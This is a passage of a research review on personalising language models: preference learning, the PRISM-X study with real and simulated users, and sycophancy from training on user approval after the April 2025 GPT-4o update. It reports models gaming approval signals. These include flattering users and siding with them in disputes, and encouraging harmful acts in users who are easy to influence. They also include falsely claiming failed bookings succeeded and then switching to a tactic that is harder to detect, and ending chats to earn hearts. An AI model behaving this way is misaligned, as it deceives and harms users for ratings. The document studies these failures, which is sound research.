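Samples of a person's writing share fewer accidental features when there are more of them. Suppose 20 features each appear by chance, and independently, in half of a person's e-mails. On average, 20/2³ = 2.5 of them will appear in all of three samples, but only 20/2⁷, or about 0.16, in all of seven. More samples don't help if the accidental features have a common cause. If all seven e-mails are to close friends, they don't show whether the writer is informal with everyone or only with friends.

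PROSE checks preferences against other samples to remove those based on chance features, but this improved the results by less than two percentage points. The preferences it removed were often harmless, because they matched what the model would have done anyway. DITTO has no such check, and its training favours whatever distinguishes the examples from the model's answers, whether or not the user cares about it.

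Differences between examples can also reveal preferences. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), a study of robots, looks for cases where a person carries out the same instruction differently in two situations. If the instruction doesn't explain the change, an unstated preference probably does. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) adds that the request determines which pattern is relevant. For example, a person preparing an apple may have habits in both how they wash it and where they put it, but only one may matter for the next task.

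Conversational feedback such as "Shorter, please" takes a second to type and identifies one feature, whereas an e-mail demonstrates dozens of features without naming them. Examples can take more work to produce. Participants in DITTO's user study changed nearly half of GPT-4's text when they made theirs, but each example provided a lot of information. When one of the researchers trained DITTO on four of their own examples, it outperformed DPO trained on up to 500 preference pairs. This result comes from one person, and it compares examples with choices between answers, not with comments on them.

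The same study compares examples with instructions more directly. GPT-4 won 51.6% of comparisons with participants' examples in its prompt and 46.9% with instructions that participants had written and refined themselves. The difference is only six wins in 128, so it doesn't show that examples communicate preferences better than instructions do. Users could also combine the two. If Ines supplied three e-mails and added "I'm only this blunt with suppliers", the model would know not to be as blunt with other people, which it couldn't learn from more e-mails to suppliers.

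### Observed computer use

Software can also collect demonstrations without asking the user for them. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) presents a system that takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks, then has a vision model describe what changed. It can also read notifications. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) uses past activity to predict what a person will do next. In one example, a user switched between a cricket match and charts from a machine-learning experiment. A prediction that the user would keep returning to both scored 0.72, while one that ended with the user reading YouTube comments scored 0.52.

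Recording a user's screen takes almost no effort from the user and covers much more than writing, but it is a more ambiguous guide to what they want. A finished e-mail is something the person chose to send, whereas a screen recording also captures distractions, mistakes and habits they might like to break. A model that predicts all of these correctly may still not be able to identify which ones an assistant should support.

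## Testing personalised models on 530 people and on simulated copies of them

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues compared personalised models with one trained on everyone's preferences together, which the human tests described so far, including FSPO's, did not do. The experiment involved 530 of the 1,500 people whose ratings make up the PRISM dataset. Kirk and colleagues then repeated it with simulated copies of the participants to see how closely the copies matched the real people.

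### The same people two years later

The participants had rated chat models' answers in November 2023 and returned in September 2025. They came from 52 countries, though 42% were born in the UK or the US. Each of them compared four models:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as Meta released it.
- The prompted model was Llama with a description of the participant in its prompt.
- The pooled model was the generic one after pooled DPO training on the PRISM preferences.
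- The individual model was the generic one after training on the same preferences, with a learned user embedding for each participant.

Each participant was randomly assigned one of four versions of the prompted model. The model had either 8 or 70 billion parameters, and the description contained either basic demographic facts alone or those facts plus the participant's own statement of how an AI should behave and a GPT-4o summary of their past choices.

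Each participant held conversations on four themes: anything they liked, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing, which was not a theme in PRISM. For each theme, they wrote one opening message and saw all four models' answers side by side, in random order and under names such as "Model A". After choosing the answer they liked best, they continued with all four models for at least two minutes, sending about three messages to each. They then ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each.

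The training data was two years old and could have been out of date, especially as the share of participants who used a language model daily had risen from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025. But when participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. That figure may overstate how stable their preferences were, because people easily agree with their own words, and 47% edited the statement when invited to. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% to 50% of participants.

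### Ten learned tokens for each person

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B) before processing it. A soft token is a list of the same length that training adjusts directly, so it doesn't have to correspond to any word. The individual model processes ten soft tokens, which make up the user embedding, before each prompt.

Learning all 40,960 numbers separately for each person would take far more data than anyone had provided, since PRISM contains only about 46 ratings per participant. The system therefore builds every embedding e from ten shared components:

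```
e_u = w_1·V_1 + w_2·V_2 + … + w_10·V_10
```

Each component V is a full set of ten soft tokens that all users share, and only the ten weights w are specific to user u. The components have no labels, but if one happened to encourage short answers and another a warm tone, a user who wanted brief, friendly answers would have high weights on both.

Kirk and colleagues trained the weights, the components and a LoRA add-on together with personalised DPO (P-DPO), a method that one of them, Liu Leqi, had helped to develop. It extends DPO as follows:

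```
h(u) = β·log[ π(y_w|x,u) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β·log[ π(y_l|x,u) / π_ref(y_l|x) ]

loss = −α·log σ( h(u) ) − (1 − α)·log σ( h(u_0) )
```

The quantity h(u) measures how much training has favoured the preferred answer when the prompt begins with user u's embedding. The second term of the loss repeats the calculation with a generic embedding, u_0, that isn't tied to any user. The setting α, which was 0.5 here, divides the training between the two terms.

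Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. When someone in the minority chooses a long answer, the first term makes long answers more probable for that person. The second term makes them slightly more probable with the generic embedding, but the majority's choices do the same for short answers more often, so the generic embedding ends up favouring short answers. A new user would start with this generic embedding, but everyone in the experiment already had their own embedding.

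### A small gap between individual and pooled training

Participants preferred both trained models to the generic one and liked the prompted model least. The first column gives the share of trials in which they chose a model's opening answer, and the others compare later judgements with those of the generic model:

| Model | Chosen after one answer | Rating out of 100 | Weekly price offered |
|---|---|---|---|
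| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

The prices were hypothetical, since nobody received a subscription. The models ranked in the same order on every measure, and the ranking did not depend significantly on the theme, even for emotional wellbeing.

Pooled training achieved three-quarters of the individual model's gain in ratings without information about who was asking, and the remaining gap was 1.46 points. In the rankings, the individual model had a win rate of 59% against the generic model and 51% against the pooled one. The margin of error on the second figure runs from 49% to 53%, so the rankings don't show a difference between individual and pooled training.

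The ratings show a statistically significant difference, but this depends on how one treats technical failures. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message instead of an answer, and the pooled model had the most failures. The 1.46-point difference comes from a calculation that adjusts for these errors. When Kirk and colleagues removed every trial with an error, the difference fell to 0.68 points, and among the 399 participants who saw no errors, it was 0.41. Both of these smaller differences are well within the margin of error.

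It is also uncertain whether the gap comes from the participants' own embeddings, because the individual model had extra parameters and a different training objective from the pooled one. The experiment did not test the individual model with the generic embedding or with another participant's.

Individual training may have added so little for several reasons. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may share more preferences than expected, and that returning participants may have raised the same subjects as before, which would let the pooled model infer their tastes from their questions. The method also had only ten weights and a few dozen ratings with which to describe each person. All the models were instructed to answer in about 50 words, as in the original PRISM conversations. This left little scope to adapt length, which is one of the preferences on which users differ most, according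 to Jin and colleagues' personas. The result is strong evidence about this method with short answers, but it does not show how much personalisation could achieve with other methods or longer answers.

It does agree with the small gains that Nam and colleagues found on PRISM, which makes FSPO's much larger gain there look more unusual.

### How much of the preference was for length

Training on the PRISM ratings made answers longer. The first answers of the two trained models averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by about 1.57. The trained models' extra 49 characters over the generic model would alone multiply the odds by 1.57^0.49, or about 1.25. The odds actually rose by a factor of 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the individual one.

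Kirk and colleagues also repeated their main calculations with length as an additional variable. Each cell gives the result before and after this adjustment. For the two rows of odds, 1 means no difference from the generic model:

| Compared with the generic model | Individual | Pooled | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being chosen after one answer | 1.46 → 1.14 | 1.31 → 1.02 | 0.80 → 0.98 |
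| Odds of ranking first after the conversation | 1.70 → 1.19 | 1.60 → 1.19 | 0.80 → 1.00 |
| Rating out of 100 | +5.78 → +3.26 | +4.33 → +2.54 | −3.61 → −1.96 |

The researchers conclude that individual training has benefits beyond longer text, because the individual model kept an advantage on all three measures. The opening choices are the best evidence for this, because the pooled model lost its advantage entirely in them. After a full conversation, however, the two models had identical odds. These later figures are harder to interpret because people may write more to a model they like, and so receive more text from it.

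The adjustment may also remove a real benefit. If participants found 50 words too few to answer their questions, a model that wrote more had correctly learned what they wanted. Length is misleading mainly when the extra text is not useful.

### Why the written profiles did badly

The model prompted with a description of the user did poorly mostly because its answers were shorter. The description brought no benefit even with length taken into account. Participants then chose the prompted model about as often as the generic one, but still rated it about two points lower.

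Kirk and colleagues warn that they used small open models and did not refine the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with the strongest models. In their own comparison, however, participants rated the 70-billion-parameter version six points lower than the 8-billion one. Adding the GPT-4o summary and the participant's own statement made no significant difference to ratings. But even the larger model was far weaker than the models in current commercial assistants.

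The experiment also placed the same description in front of every message. An assistant with a memory like PAHF's retrieves only the notes that seem relevant, so it should be less likely to mention a user's job when the question is about a headache. The experiment did not test the pooled model with a profile in its prompt, which would show whether a written profile helps a model that has already had the same general training as the model it is compared with.

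On cost, the embedding had a clear advantage. It took up ten tokens, while the descriptions averaged 175 or 581.

Participants also chose the opening answer that felt most personalised to them, and in 79.4% of trials it was the one they liked best. They were more likely to pick the pooled model, which had no information about them, than the generic one, and least likely to pick the prompted model, which had an explicit description of them. People apparently can't tell from a single short answer whether a model has used information about them. Asking users whether an answer feels personal may therefore measure little more than whether they like it.

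### Traits that training increased and people rewarded

GPT-5.4 scored the models' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on sycophancy, relationship-seeking, specificity and opinionatedness. A relationship-seeking model presented itself as a companion, for example by claiming shared experiences. The specificity score measured how concrete and tailored the content was, and the opinionatedness score measured how readily the model took a position.

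The table compares the two trained models with the other two. The last column estimates how much a one-point increase in each trait raised a participant's rating, with length and the other traits held constant:

| Trait | Change with training | Rating points per one-point increase |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | no effect |

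Multiplying the columns gives a rough estimate of how much each trait contributed to the ratings. The increase in specificity corresponds to 2.2 rating points, sycophancy to 1.1 and relationship-seeking to 0.7. Participants therefore rewarded useful detail most, but they also gave higher ratings to answers that flattered them. The contribution from sycophancy was nearly as large as the ratings gap between individual and pooled training.

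These are correlations, and GPT-5.4 gave all the trait scores. Its repeated scores agreed closely, so it was consistent, but people might have distinguished sycophancy from ordinary courtesy differently. The average scores were also low. The individual model had the highest sycophancy score of the four models, at 3.1 out of 10.

If people rate slightly flattering answers slightly higher, preference training teaches the model to flatter them, even if nobody asks for flattery. Pooling the data didn't prevent this, because many participants shared the preference. A few minutes of conversation can't show whether people would still want these traits after months of use, or whether the traits would harm them.

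### Which data people would let a model use

After the conversations, participants considered six ways in which a model might learn about them. For each one they rated from 0 to 100 whether it would be useful, leave them in control and feel comfortable. These are the average scores:

| Source of information | Average score |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user has written | 75.8 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 72.8 |
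| Full chat history | 64.0 |
| Demographic facts | 60.7 |
| Psychological characteristics, such as mood | 49.7 |
| Physical reactions filmed by a camera | 35.8 |

Kirk and colleagues call the first two methods active, because the user deliberately provides the information, and the other four passive. Active methods averaged 74.2 and passive ones 52.5. Ratings varied widely among the passive methods, with participants finding chat history far more acceptable than a camera.

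Chat history matters most for the methods that learn from ordinary conversation. Participants rated it only 5.6 points below written instructions for usefulness, but about 15 points lower for control and comfort. They seem to object more to a model drawing conclusions without asking than to personalisation itself. A system could show users what it has inferred and let them correct it, though the survey did not ask about that option.

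The people in this sample had twice agreed to rate answers for research, so they may be unusually comfortable with it. Stated attitudes also don't show what people would accept in practice. Written instructions were the most popular source of information, but the prompted model, which relied partly on such instructions for half of the participants, came last in the experiment.

### Simulated copies of the participants

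GPT-4o simulated each participant using a prompt that contained the person's demographic details, description of their values and statement about how an AI should behave. The prompt left out the ratings from 2023, so the simulated copies were based on less information than was available.

Kirk and colleagues had the copies rank the models in two tests. In one, a copy first read the participant's four conversations on a theme. In the other, it first held its own conversations with the models on that theme. The researchers compared the copies' rankings with people's rankings in 1,855 trials.

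Both kinds of copy ranked the models much as people had. Their overall scores had a correlation with people's scores of 0.99 for copies that read the participants' conversations and 0.98 for those that held their own. A high correlation is fairly easy to get with only four models, one of them clearly unpopular. The copies that read the real conversations also ranked the pooled model above the individual one, reversing people's order for the two models that matter most for personalisation.

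The copies did much worse at predicting what a particular person would choose. As a standard for comparison, Kirk and colleagues checked how often a participant's ratings and ranking in the same trial identified the same favourite. The second column counts how often two models appear in the same order, converted from a statistic called Kendall's τ:

| Compared with the participant's ranking | Same favourite | Two models in the same order |
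|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Copy that held its own conversations | 32.3% | about 56% |
| Copy that read the participant's conversations | 40.1% | about 61% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | about 79% |

Random guessing is a low standard for judging the simulated copies' predictions. The results imply that participants ranked the individual model first in about a third of trials, so a program that always predicted that choice would have matched the accuracy of the simulated copies that held their own conversations.

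The 68.8% is an unfair target for those copies, though, because a participant who talked to the same models about something else might also have chosen a different favourite. It is a better standard for the copies that read the real conversations, since they judged the same text as the participant. Those copies still failed to pick the participant's favourite three times in five.

One reason is that the order of the models influenced the copies' rankings far too much. Since the order was random, each position should have contained the favourite 25% of the time. Among people, the shares ranged from 23% to 29%. Copies reading the real conversations ranked the first model best in 33.8% of trials and the last in 15.0%, despite a warning about this bias in their instructions. For copies that held their own conversations, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%.

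Position bias also helps explain how the overall ranking could be right when individual predictions were so poor. Each model appeared in every position equally often, so the bias roughly cancelled out across all the trials, but it could easily decide the winner of a single trial. Later models may do better, since Soumik found that order hardly affected the judgements of five newer models.

### Conversations that people would not have had

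The copies also chose different subjects. They often discussed general policy questions such as remote work or a universal basic income, while only people raised certain divisive subjects, including abortion, UK immigration and the war between Israel and the Palestinians. People also brought up events that happened after GPT-4o was trained. Conversations varied much more from person to person than from copy to copy, especially on emotional wellbeing.

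GPT-5.4 scored how both groups wrote, again from 1 to 10:

| Trait of the user's messages | People | Simulated copies |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |
| Sycophancy towards the assistant | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Relationship-seeking | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Unprompted personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repetition of the profile's wording | 1.36 | 3.62 |

People wrote in fragments and made grammatical mistakes, whereas their simulated copies wrote polished messages despite instructions to sound casual. The copies also often thanked or praised the assistant. Giving a copy the participant's real opening message did not noticeably improve its predictions.

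In turn, the models' answers to simulated users scored 0.41 points higher on sycophancy, 0.85 higher on specificity and 1.25 higher on opinionatedness than their answers to real users. A developer who measured a model's sycophancy with simulated users would therefore get a different result than with real users.

People's messages showed almost no sycophancy at the start of a conversation and only slightly more as it went on, and they remained less sycophantic than the model's answers. The simulated copies became more sycophantic than the model as soon as they had an answer to react to, and their sycophancy kept increasing.

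Kirk and colleagues studied how users and the two trained models affected each other's sycophancy in conversations with at least three user messages. In human conversations, when a user's message was one point more sycophantic, the model's next answer was 0.15 points more sycophantic, after adjusting for its previous answer. A more sycophantic answer also preceded a slightly more sycophantic user message, so the two sides reinforced each other a little. With simulated users, a one-point increase in the user's sycophancy instead preceded a 0.08-point decrease in the model's, so a test with simulated users would have missed this escalation.

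Systems that learn from users' replies will get a different training signal from real users than from simulated ones if real users thank the model less, explain less and write less clearly. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested personalisation in such a system using only simulated users.

### Simulated customers

By 2026, GPT-4o with a simple persona was an old and basic simulated user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 simulators, including four models trained specifically to imitate users or write like people. The simulators played customers in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent changes orders and flight bookings for a user. For comparison, 451 people played the same customers on 165 tasks with the same agent.

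Zhou and colleagues measured how often certain features appeared in the messages of simulators (M) and people (H), then calculated a similarity score for each feature:

```
similarity = 100 · 2·min(M, H) / (M + H)
```

For example, 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives GPT-4o a score of about 7 out of 100. The overall index combines such scores with how closely the agent's success rate with simulated users, and their opinions of the agent, matched the results with people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with the others. The specially trained simulators scored between 46.9 and 67.2. Outside OpenAI's models, more capable models were not reliably better simulators.

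The simulators were mostly too helpful. They gave order numbers and other details at once, stayed polite and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Zhou and colleagues tried to correct GPT-5-mini with a prompt describing the differences they had found. Some features became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

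In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the simulator, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, could raise an agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to attempt 18 of the τ-bench shopping tasks.

The simulator underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on some easier ones. On tasks where the agent had failed in all five attempts with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with them. Chance explains some of this, because tasks chosen for five failures would probably go better on another attempt even with the same simulator. But the average gap between simulated and human success rates also differed between groups, at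 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users. They attributed 48.9% of the simulated failures to the agent alone, but only 24.5% of the human ones. In most of the human failures, the user had misunderstood the task or left something out. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes and overlook its difficulty with unclear requests.

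Neither study tested personalisation, and the participants were acting out assigned tasks. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* is more relevant because it tests a personalised research tool, which infers a researcher's interests from their papers, proposes ways to adapt a report and then writes it. The tool did well with synthetic users and LLM judges, but the judges failed to predict real users' verdicts. When 21 researchers tried the tool in 90-minute interviews, they were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. They also identified nine kinds of error that the automatic tests had missed. For example, some profiles overstated what the user knew, and some adaptations moved away from the user's question.

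Such checks with real people are rare. The same paper counted 31 studies of personalisation at a leading language-technology conference in 2025, and only two had tested their systems with the intended users.

### Where simulated users are useful

Simulated users are most useful when a researcher needs to know the true preference. Liang and colleagues could test whether PAHF detected a change in preference from tea to coffee because they had made the change themselves. With real people, they would have had to wait for someone's taste to change and might not have known when it did. Tests with simulated users can show that a method can learn a certain kind of preference, but not how often real people have such preferences or express them clearly enough for the method to learn them.

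Simulated users can also help compare very different models and reveal obvious faults before people take part. Zhou and colleagues recommend using them for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks, including easy and hard ones from every area, to check whether the ranking holds. Kirk and colleagues advise randomising the order of answers, starting some conversations from current news and making simulated users write more like people.

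Simulated users are much less suitable for predicting one person's choice or for measuring a small advantage. Even with 530 people and four conversations each, the margin of error on the gap between individual and pooled training was about ±1.3 rating points. Simulating many more users would reduce the random error at little cost, but it would not remove the errors they share. If they all prefer one model's style slightly more than people do, a larger test will make the wrong answer look more certain.

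Both kinds of test would miss some faults, including sycophancy. The simulated copies favoured sycophantic answers about as strongly as the participants did, so a developer who chose between models by either group's preferences would tend to pick the more sycophantic one.

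## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and training on user approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them so readily that the company withdrew it within days. The update included a reward based on users' ratings of answers. OpenAI explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

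### What changed and what the tests showed

OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight of each reward affects how the model behaves. The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward calculated from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

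In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neither post gives the reward weights or compares the model with one trained without the new reward, so the ratings are a plausible but unproven cause.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives in every chat) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

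Tests before the release had given little warning. Automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, for which the release process had no specific test. OpenAI went ahead because users had reacted positively. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, users' preferences and usage patterns, and a model that had learned to win approval would do well on all three.

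OpenAI also said that a user's stored memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

The update gave the same model to all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, so it was not a case of personalisation. But methods that learn from an individual's reactions rely on the same kind of evidence, and they may make the resulting faults harder to notice. OpenAI could see within two days that something was wrong because the fault affected all its users. If a model became sycophantic with only one person, the company's averages would barely change, and that person might be happy with it. OpenAI nevertheless promised more personalisation as part of its response, including a choice of personalities and ways for users to influence a conversation through immediate feedback.

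### How approval can reverse a ranking

Like the choices in preference pairs, approval is only a proxy for benefit, and training on it favours whatever wins approval.

Suppose Ines asks about her plan for a second bakery, in which she has forgotten to include the rent. One answer points this out and the other praises the plan. The model's reward is:

```
reward = 0.7 · helpfulness + 0.3 · safety + w · approval
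```

The weights are ones that Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used when training a model for Meta's chatbot, with w set to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They applied each reward to its own set of prompts, whereas this example adds the rewards together. The scores are invented:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Approval | Reward, w = 0 | Reward, w = 0.1 | Reward, w = 0.3 |
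|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the missing rent | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.830 | 0.860 | 0.920 |
| Praises the plan | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.725 | 0.815 | 0.995 |

Praise earns a higher reward than the correction only once w exceeds 0.175, but a smaller weight on approval can still make the model more sycophantic. If the model originally gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the formula for the best outcome of reinforcement learning implies that it will praise the plan 26% of the time with w = 0, 39% with w = 0.1 and 68% with w = 0.3.

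Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general rule for such changes. If each answer either agrees with a user's false belief or corrects it, then:

```
change in the share of agreeing answers = p · (1 − p) · (m_agree − m_correct) / Z
```

Here p is the share of answers that agreed before training. The two m terms are the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting answers, and Z is its average over all answers. If the model almost never agreed with the false belief, p is close to 0 and training changes little. But because the exponential gives very high rewards disproportionate weight, a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. Choosing the best of many answers, as in RLHI's User-Based Rewards, has a similar effect.

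Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. To avoid penalising justified agreement, a developer would have to know which of a user's beliefs are false. This is feasible when a user has left an item out of a budget, but much harder when the user is describing a quarrel with a relative.

### How strongly people prefer agreement

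This mechanism causes trouble only if the ratings favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta checked three public datasets of human preferences. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers played the part of users, and by 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where visitors voted on answers to their own questions. The gap was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew on annotators in five countries. In each dataset, the most common result was that both answers were equally agreeable.

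The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, so the data do not support the claim that people always reward flattery. But for false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the preference differed sharply between datasets, at 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena most resembles ratings from ChatGPT's users, because its voters had a personal stake in the answer. The datasets also contain different topics and answers, so the voters' personal stake may not explain the whole gap.

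Replacing human ratings with an LLM judge may not prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 desirable-sounding values, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. After training with such instructions, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The researchers had chosen values likely to cause sycophancy. When they tested 20 randomly chosen values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

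### Simulated users who were easy to influence

Before the GPT-4o incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had examined how far training on approval could go. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in repeated rounds of KTO, using positive and negative ratings from simulated users. The model learned harmful behaviour in four settings:

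- In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs.
- When a booking failed, it claimed success or tried to talk the user out of the trip. The user couldn't see the error.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks.
- In political discussions, it agreed with even extreme views.

In these tests, the model could get good ratings from every user by harmful means. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, so they reduced the share of such users to 2%. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart using background information in the prompt, which described the easily influenced users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect remained when the descriptions didn't mention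 gullibility.

The model gets more approval by telling the two groups apart, just as it would if they disagreed about the length of an answer, and training on approval treats both cases the same way.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training examples. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about bookings to discouraging them, which was harder to detect. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with users of whom 2% were easily influenced.

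These results show that a model can learn to exploit such users in training if they exist and it has some way to recognise them. The results can't show how common such users are, because the ratings were simulated and the researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble. They call one of these settings, the advice on risky actions, unrealistic. They expect the effects to be worse if each user has a separate add-on, such as LoRA, but did not test this.

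### Approval from real users

Han and colleagues' experiment at Meta provides later evidence from real people. They trained a reward model to predict when a user would mark an answer with a heart, which happened for about 0.1% of answers. They then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with different weights on this prediction and compared them on live traffic, with at least a million prompts for each version:

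| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. The answers became more cheerful but not longer, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual company. The model also learned to end conversations unnecessarily, because users often gave a heart when saying goodbye. With the highest weight, it sometimes repeated "bye" on every turn. The reward model gave lower scores to some justified refusals, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to offset this.

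This behaviour was much milder than in Williams and colleagues' simulations, and Han and colleagues compared kinds of conversation rather than users who were more or less vulnerable. But the result confirms that a model trained on real approval can learn to produce the signs of a satisfying conversation in ways that make it less helpful.

People may also fail to notice harm when they rate an adviser. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers pursued a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. The experiment shows that ratings could fail to expose a hidden objective, but not that training on ratings would produce one, because the researchers gave the advisers their objective directly. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* also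 cites a study of 10,101 people in which a model's tendency to attempt manipulation did not reliably predict its success, so counting manipulative answers is a poor substitute for measuring their effects on people.

### How sycophantic answers affect people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured some of those effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, using three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

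In two of the experiments, about 1,600 participants imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The second also varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat their actions either as justified and morally acceptable or as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

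The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed people's answers compared with the disapproving ones, in points on scales that went up to 7:

| Participants' judgement | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
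| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one. Whether the reply's tone was warmer or more neutral made no significant difference to participants' willingness to repair the relationship. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

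The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts, which is the more realistic test. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral adviser for comparison because, they say, people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. The personal conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Apart from the letters, the experiments measured what people said they would do after a single session, not whether they later made peace or returned to the chatbot.

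Even so, people gave higher ratings to answers that took their side, although they were less willing to repair the relationship after reading them. A model trained on these ratings would learn to take the user's side. In PRISM-X, too, participants rated more sycophantic answers somewhat higher.

### What developers have changed and measured since

After the incident, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch, even if users liked the model. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before release.

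The company also promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. This would help if people came to regret flattering answers, but it would help less if the company measured satisfaction by whether people returned, because Cheng and colleagues' participants were more inclined to return to the sycophantic adviser. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with chatbots, cites chat-log evidence that conversations tended to continue when a chatbot endorsed a user's delusions. Han and colleagues chose hearts as their signal partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using Meta's chatbot.

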